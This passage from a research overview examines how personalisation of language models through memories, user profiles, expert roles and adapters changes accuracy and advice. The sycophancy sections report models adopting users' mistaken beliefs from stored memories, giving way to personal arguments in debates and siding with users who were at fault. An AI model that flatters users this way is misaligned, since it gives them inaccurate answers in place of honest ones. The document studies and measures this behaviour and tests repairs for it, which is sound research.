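| Random guessing | nothing | 25% | – |
| GPT-5-Chat | full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after training with a memory | its own notes, up to 2,048 tokens | 55.2% | 60.7% |

Jiang and colleagues trained the small Qwen models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on 18,000 similar questions about other simulated users. The training taught the models to read and summarise user histories in general, while the facts about each user stayed in the prompt. The Qwen models' lead over GPT-5-Chat may be smaller with real users, because GPT-5 generated both the training and test questions, which gave the Qwen models practice on that kind of question.

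Cutting the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens by removing irrelevant conversations did not significantly improve performance. The models therefore seem to have more trouble interpreting the clues than finding them. Across the OpenAI models in the study, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that matched a stereotype about the user and 33.0% for preferences that went against one. When a model had to distinguish another person's preference from the user's own, accuracy fell to 17.5%, which is below chance on the multiple-choice questions. The models may often have treated the other person's preference as the user's.

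*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 54 models could predict 42 real people's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their tastes and habits. The participants also logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days. The models' average score was 34.8% with no information about the participant and 47.2% with the full log. Adding a written profile raised it by only another 3.5 points. This fits the earlier finding that personal details such as age and nationality barely improved predictions once a model had seen a person's choices.

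The best score with the log alone was 55.0%. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2% when it also had the profile and a deliberately vague summary of the participant's survey answers, which a real assistant would not have. People might answer some of these questions differently on another day, so even a perfect model might not score 100%. About half of the events in each log are synthetic. The benchmark still works without them, but removing them lowered four models' scores with the full log by 2 to 11 points.

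These tests mostly reward a model for using what it knows about a user, but models also use preferences that don't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) found that models ignored an irrelevant preference in only 6% to 38% of cases, compared with 86% for people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore trains a reward model on users' judgements of whether and how a memory should shape an answer.

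### Telling a model to be an expert

Many users try to get better answers by starting a prompt with a role, such as "You are a world-class physics expert". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often recommend roles in their guidance, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal.

Zheng, Pei and Logeswaran (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. On average, adding a role didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy rose when they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, but methods for predicting that role often did no better than choosing at random. Picking the best result afterwards is similar to measuring pass@k, so accuracy could rise even if the roles only changed the answers at random.

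*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a later test on harder academic questions, similarly found that expert roles didn't reliably improve accuracy, and that roles as experts in the wrong field sometimes lowered it. Roles with little knowledge, such as a young child, often made the answers less accurate. This asymmetry makes sense, since a model can imitate someone who knows less than it does but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

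In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that giving a model an expert role lowered its accuracy on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a brief expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When given the role of a maths expert, it miscounted the possible outcomes and answered incorrectly. The researchers suggest that the role makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but the accuracy scores alone don't establish this.

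The same roles improved other qualities. When asked to write an email requesting feedback on a report, a model in the role of a writing expert added a subject line and specific questions, and a judge model scored the email 9 out of 10 instead of 7. A "safety monitor" role increased refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Scores for science answers also rose, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a structure the judge preferred rather than to new knowledge. An expert role can therefore make an answer sound more authoritative without making it more likely to be correct.

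The effect of assigning a role depends on the model. In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, almost any role improved scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject. The extra text seems to have helped more than the claim of expertise. The models tested were fairly small open models, and the loss of accuracy that roles can cause may be smaller in leading models.

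### Personalisation in the weights

A developer can also give each user a separate adapter. With W for the model's original weights, training chooses the adapter's weights A to minimise the average of

−ln(probability of the user's preferred answer, given the prompt and the weights W + A)

over examples from that user. An adapter with 3 million weights at 16 bits each takes up about 6 megabytes, so a million users would need about 6 terabytes. A greater difficulty is that most users provide few clear examples of what they prefer, and a large adapter can easily overfit to them.

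Preference models need less data from each user because they describe a user as a mixture of preferences that many people share. The score of an answer for one user is

w₁ × r₁(answer) + w₂ × r₂(answer) + …

Each r scores the answer on one shared preference, and the weights w say how much this user cares about each. The probability that the user prefers answer A to answer B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

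Suppose r₁ rewards brevity and r₂ rewards warmth. Answer A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and answer B scores 0 for brevity and 2 for warmth. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 1.6 and B scores 0.4, so the user should prefer A about 77% of the time. For a user with the opposite weights, the figure is 23%. The developer learns the shared scores from many people's choices, so only the two weights have to be estimated for a new user. The method works less well for someone whose tastes don't fit any mixture of the shared preferences. A preference model only ranks answers, so the system must still use it to choose among several drafts or to train the language model.

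Hu and colleagues compared an adapter with a prompt that carried the same information, although the information described expert roles rather than users. Their method, PRISM, has the model answer questions with and without a role, then judge which answer is better. It keeps the cases where the role helped and trains an adapter to reproduce those answers without the role in the prompt. It also trains a gate that switches the adapter off for questions where the role wouldn't help. With a long role description in the prompt, the model lost 5.3 points on MMLU. PRISM kept the model's accuracy on such tests and still improved its style and safety. Much of the advantage probably came from the gate, since inserting the role in the prompt only when it was useful could also avoid some of the losses.

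With an adapter, the model doesn't have to process the same notes in every prompt, but adapters are harder to correct. A user who starts eating meat again can delete one line from a list of memories, whereas an adapter would need more training. Because of the problems with teaching facts through fine-tuning, adapters are also better suited to lasting habits of style than to details such as an allergy or a travel date.

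## What personal context does to accuracy, agreement and advice

The text that a personalisation feature adds to a prompt can make a model less accurate, make it more likely to agree with the user, or change its advice as well as its tone. The cause might be a claim by the user, a profile of the user, or the way a memory system stores earlier conversations. These causes are easy to confuse because a saved note about a user's mistaken belief combines all three.

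The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on the risk to accuracy. In one, a profile made almost no difference to how often models accepted a user's wrong answer, while in the other, memory systems made models adopt users' mistakes much more often.

### A wrong answer with and without a profile

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on 999 multiple-choice questions about philosophy and law. The prompt included "I strongly believe the answer is", followed by a randomly chosen wrong option. The personalised version also included a profile of the user, 100 to 150 words long, with details such as age, education, income and personality but no opinions on the subject.

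The user's claim lowered accuracy in philosophy by an average of 14 percentage points without a profile and 15 with one. In law, the figures were 15 and 16. For eight of the nine models in philosophy and seven in law, the profile made no significant difference to how often they chose the user's wrong answer. Mistral Small 3.2 agreed with the user less often in law with a profile (57.2%) than without one (67.8%).

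The loss of accuracy therefore came from the user's claim about the answer. A model can't infer which answer a user would like to hear from knowing that the user is a conscientious retiree, and in this test the user had already named an answer. The models had to reply with a single letter, so the result may not hold when they can reason first.

### A mistake stored as a memory

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tested what happens when the mistake comes from an earlier conversation. One language model played a user with a misconception, and another played an assistant who corrected it, for up to four turns each. The researchers then asked a model a question for which the misconception suggested a specific wrong answer. The model saw either the full conversation or notes extracted from it by a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep).

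The sycophancy rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly without any context. If the model gets 180 questions right on its own and then switches to the user's wrong answer on 9 of them, the rate is 5%.

One question asks which lifestyle factors do not distort comparisons between the health of vegetarians and meat-eaters. Smoking does distort them if one group smokes more. In the conversation, the user insists that both groups smoke about equally, and the assistant disagrees. These are shortened versions of what the model received:

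| Context | Content | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Correct |
| Mem0's note | The user believes that smoking habits are similar across diets and therefore concentrates on diet. | Wrong |
| Summary of the conversation | The user argues that smoking habits are similar. The assistant replies that they often differ and that studies should allow for this. | Correct |

Mem0's note accurately records what the user believes but leaves out the correction, and the model apparently treated the belief as evidence.

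Averaged over five models, the sycophancy rates were:

| Questions | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 3.3% | 7.9% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Moral choices | 7.9% | 50.6% | 39.3% | 20.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the increase over the full conversation as up to 40%, but the detailed results vary more. They range from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of 11 in science and medicine, and show rises of 8 to 54 points on moral choices.

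The moral results are harder to interpret as errors. In one scenario, a boy wants to keep his lunch money from a bully, and the model must choose whether he should stand up to the bully or run away. The approved answer is to stand up to him, but the user in the earlier conversation thought walking away was safer. By switching to running away, a model might be respecting the user's values on a question where they matter. The scenarios come from a dataset that excluded controversial norms, but the science and medicine results are still the better measure of lost accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the science and medicine questions fell only from 87.9% with the full conversation to 85.7% with Mem0. On a maths test, it was right about 97% of the time, and memory made almost no difference.

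### Why the two results differ

Most of the difference seems to come from what the added text contains. Kelley and Riedl's profiles contained no beliefs about the questions, and the user's claim was in the prompt whether or not a profile was added. In the other study, the memory contained the claim, usually without the correction.

Other results from Bensal and colleagues support this explanation. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on moral choices was 43.7% when the assistant had agreed with the user and 42.1% when it had firmly disagreed, so the assistant's objections made little difference. When the user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%. With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant said, the assistant's disagreement lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. Stored beliefs can also help. When the user had been right, the model corrected 86.7% of its own mistakes on moral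 choices and 37.8% in science and medicine with Mem0's notes.

The way a prompt presents the stored text also matters. On moral choices, the rate was 31.2% when the prompt listed the extracted notes as memories and 20.0% when it presented the same notes as earlier chat. When the prompt listed the full conversation as a memory, the rate was 21.4%. GPT-5.2's rate with an ordinary chat history was about 6%. The researchers name extraction as the main cause, but these figures suggest that presenting text as a memory can matter about as much. A model may treat a listed memory as something the user wants it to apply.

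The researchers tried three repairs on Mem0:

| Version | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral choices | Accuracy on a memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included in extraction | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary instead of extracted notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

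Including the assistant's messages often led Mem0 to record both sides of the argument as the user's own conflicting opinions. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse over a long history. Still, the results show that a memory system can keep useful facts without making a model this sycophantic.

These conversations were artificial, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real context from each of 38 people. Models tended to agree with the user more when they had this context, and the largest increases came with memory profiles. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could accurately infer it from the context. This fits the explanation above, as does OpenAI's suspicion that stored memories sometimes worsened the sycophancy of its withdrawn GPT-4o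 update.

### Warmer answers and more challenging advice

A profile without opinions can still change how a model gives advice. Kelley and Riedl tested this on 250 personal questions, such as how to avoid regretting a large purchase, and on 250 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. GPT-4o mini compared each model's answers with and without a profile. If the profile made no difference, the personalised answer would win half of the comparisons:

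| Personalised answer judged to have more | Personal advice | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Blame placed on the user | – | 50.3% |

With a profile, the models sounded more sympathetic and less direct, but on personal questions they were also more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a profile gives the model information it can use to diagnose the user's problem. For example, the model might tell an anxious person that the real problem is fear of making mistakes rather than the purchase itself. These percentages measure how often the judge noticed a difference, not how large it was. The judge could rate a response as more hedged because of one extra "perhaps".

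In debates, the judge found the personalised reply more open to the user's position 70.4% of the time. One or two sentences about the user's age, gender, education, work and income were enough to produce this effect. A description of Washington, DC had no such effect on the model tested with it, so the longer prompt was not the cause. However, the judge's instructions defined openness by features such as hedging words, questions and invitations to discuss, so the result is mainly evidence of a change in style.

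A harder test was whether a model gave up its position over ten rounds of disagreement. A profile alone did not significantly increase how often Qwen3 235B gave way. When its opponent argued from personal experience, the odds of it giving way were about 2.4 times as high (e^0.87, from a fitted coefficient of 0.87). Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes models less independent when they act as a peer rather than an adviser. Their evidence supports this for personal arguments within the conversation, but much less for background profiles.

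### Opinions in a profile

Profiles change a model's conclusions much more when they include the user's opinions. In their study of hidden costs, Wang and colleagues used profiles with ten attributes, including age, health, emotional state and a stated preference. They tested 13 models with no personal context, with a profile, with retrieved memories and with both.

In one test, the model had to assess a thinker or school of thought that the user had strong views about. For instance, a user who found German idealism deliberately obscure asked about Hegel's place in the history of philosophy. GPT-5.4 referred to the user's preference and wrote that "Hegel often seems to turn insight into fog".

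The table gives average scores out of 100 for this and two other tests. A higher score means that personal context changed the answer less, or left out fewer useful options:

| Test | No context | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including options useful to the user | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

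When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the affected answers switched sides. The model was therefore responding to the user's opinion rather than to the profile itself. Memories alone had a smaller effect, and adding them to a profile made the average only slightly worse.

Wang and colleagues also used Reddit posts by people at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the user 67.5% of the time without a profile, and more often with one. Kelley and Riedl found no change in blame on similar posts, perhaps because the profiles they used contained no stated preferences or current emotions.

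In one test, the user's personal details were irrelevant to the factual questions asked. When asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly, then compared it to crime statistics because the user was a retired police officer. When asked about balance sheets, it added advice on coping with new parenthood and financial anxiety. Such additions are usually more distracting than false, but user profiles also lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by up to 4.3%.

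The test of useful options is more worrying, because users can't see what a model has left out. The researchers collected the suggestions that models made to 50 users, had a model judge which ones would help each user, and checked how many of these appeared in the answers that user received. On a question about extra income, models suggested online surveys and small digital tasks when the profile was of someone aged 22 or under, and often left out professional work. They suggested crafts when the profile was of a woman, and suggested consulting less often when it was of someone in poor health.

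A shorter list isn't always worse. Human annotators rated the usefulness of these answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, at 4.6 without personal context and 4.3 with a profile and memories, although the share of useful options had halved. They rated answers to the factual questions slightly more useful with personal context (3.6 against 3.1), despite the irrelevant details. But an annotator who sees only a plausible list may not notice that it lacks the best-paid option.

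Asking the model to consider first whether it needed the personal information worked well at keeping irrelevant details out of its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on this test, when it was given a profile and memories, rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for useful options only from 22.1 to 36.3, and its resistance to sycophancy from 0.4 to 21.0. It is apparently much easier to stop a model from mentioning a user's details than to stop those details from influencing it.

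### Memories that don't apply

A memory can also distort an answer when the user has made no mistake and expressed no opinion on the subject. Feng and colleagues' benchmark, RPEval, tests when models should use stored preferences. In one of their examples, a user asks for audio to help with sleep. The memory system retrieves the user's preference for strong rhythms because it concerns music, and the model recommends energetic tracks. The retrieval step supplied the wrong memory, and the model failed to reject it.

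The low scores reported earlier for ignoring irrelevant preferences came from a test with one preference at a time. With three to eight irrelevant preferences in the prompt, models rejected all of them in 0% to 12% of cases, compared with 75% for people. Models mostly err by using irrelevant preferences rather than by missing relevant ones. GPT-4.1 recognised 96% of the cases in which a preference should determine the answer, but only 28% of the cases in which the model should ignore the preference.

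Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their evidence is weak, because the smallest of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score with a single preference.

RP-Reasoner, the proposed repair, predicts how the user would have worded the request under each possible intention. Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime, for example, would probably have mentioned rhythm. The program ranks the intentions by how well the predicted wording matches the real request, ranks them again by how plausible each is for this user, and picks the one with the lowest total. If ignoring the preference ranks first on wording and second on plausibility, its total of 3 beats the total of 4 for an intention that ranks third and first.

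The researchers tested the method on their benchmark and on failures from a large commercial assistant. The table gives the share of cases in which a model handled every preference correctly, and a severity score from 0 to 5 for the errors:

| Method | Benchmark | Commercial failures | Severity, commercial failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.3% | 48.2% | 1.90 |
| Reminder to check relevance | 1.3% | 12.6% | 3.27 |
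| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.7% | 34.2% | 2.22 |
| RP-Reasoner | 24.0% | 73.4% | 1.07 |

Feng and colleagues report that the method resolves about 80% of the commercial failures. That figure is close to the 83.4% of individual preferences it handled correctly, but the ordinary prompt already handled 54.8% correctly, so the improvement is smaller than 80% suggests. About three quarters of the benchmark answers still misused at least one preference. The reminder to use memories selectively made the commercial failures worse, so developers can't assume that such an instruction will help.

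### User identity and emotional reasoning

A user's identity can affect a model's answer even when the question is about someone else. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he receives an unexpected promotion. The correct answer is joy, whoever the user is.

The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 user profiles. In one pair, the advantaged user is a professor at a leading university with inherited wealth, and the disadvantaged user teaches part-time at three colleges and has little money. They removed questions whose answers, according to human annotators, might reasonably depend on a person's background. These are some of the scores on the remaining 33 questions:

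| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Several strong models scored lower when the user was disadvantaged, by up to about 5 points. Qwen2.5 7B scored higher, and the average gap across all 15 models was less than 1 point. Adding a profile usually changed scores more than switching from one profile to another. The scores without a profile are less certain because each is based on only 33 answers, so a single answer changes the score by 3 points.

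The paired profiles differ in education, income, family and social contacts at once, so comparing them can't show the effect of education alone. A second experiment isolated age, gender, religion and race. Mistral Large's estimated chance of a correct answer was 6 points lower for Muslim users than for Christian users. In a related test of emotional advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning was about 10 points lower for women than for men. With reasoning, it was 4 points lower. The groups that got better results varied between models, and no group did worse with every model.

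Fang and colleagues then used DPO to train two small models to prefer answers that ignore irrelevant personal details. After training on 500 examples, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users went from 5.5 points to −2.3 in Gemma 2 2B, slightly favouring disadvantaged users, and shrank from 1.7 to 0.4 in Qwen3 1.7B. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions, by 4 and 2 points respectively, which might be a side effect of teaching a model to disregard part of its prompt.

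### Personal context and the choice of model

For some of these problems, the choice of model matters more than the personal context, and for others it matters less. The table compares the average effect of adding context with the gap between the best and worst models without it, in percentage points or points out of 100:

| Test | Source of the effect | Average effect | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
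| Sycophancy in science and medicine | Mem0's notes in place of the conversation | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Sycophancy on moral choices | Mem0's notes in place of the conversation | 42.7 | 14.6 |
| Irrelevant personal details | Profile | 49.0 | 0.6 |
| Missing useful options | Profile | 37.8 | 16.1 |
| Sycophancy with a stated preference | User's opinion in the profile | 56.0 | 51.0 |
| Emotional understanding | Disadvantaged user's profile | 4.4 | 36.4 |

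In Kelley and Riedl's philosophy test, the user's claim lowered accuracy by 2 to 30 points depending on the model, and the profile added only 1 point to the average loss. In RPEval, the best model was 32 points better than the worst at ignoring a single irrelevant preference. Even the best model was 48 points behind people.

Tests without personal context can be a poor guide to how a model will behave with it. All 13 models in the hidden-costs study scored above 99 for avoiding irrelevant details when they had no profile to draw on. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. Profiles can also reverse a ranking. Llama 3.2 90B scored 12 points higher than the much smaller Qwen3 4B in emotional understanding without a profile, but about 10 points lower with an advantaged user's profile.
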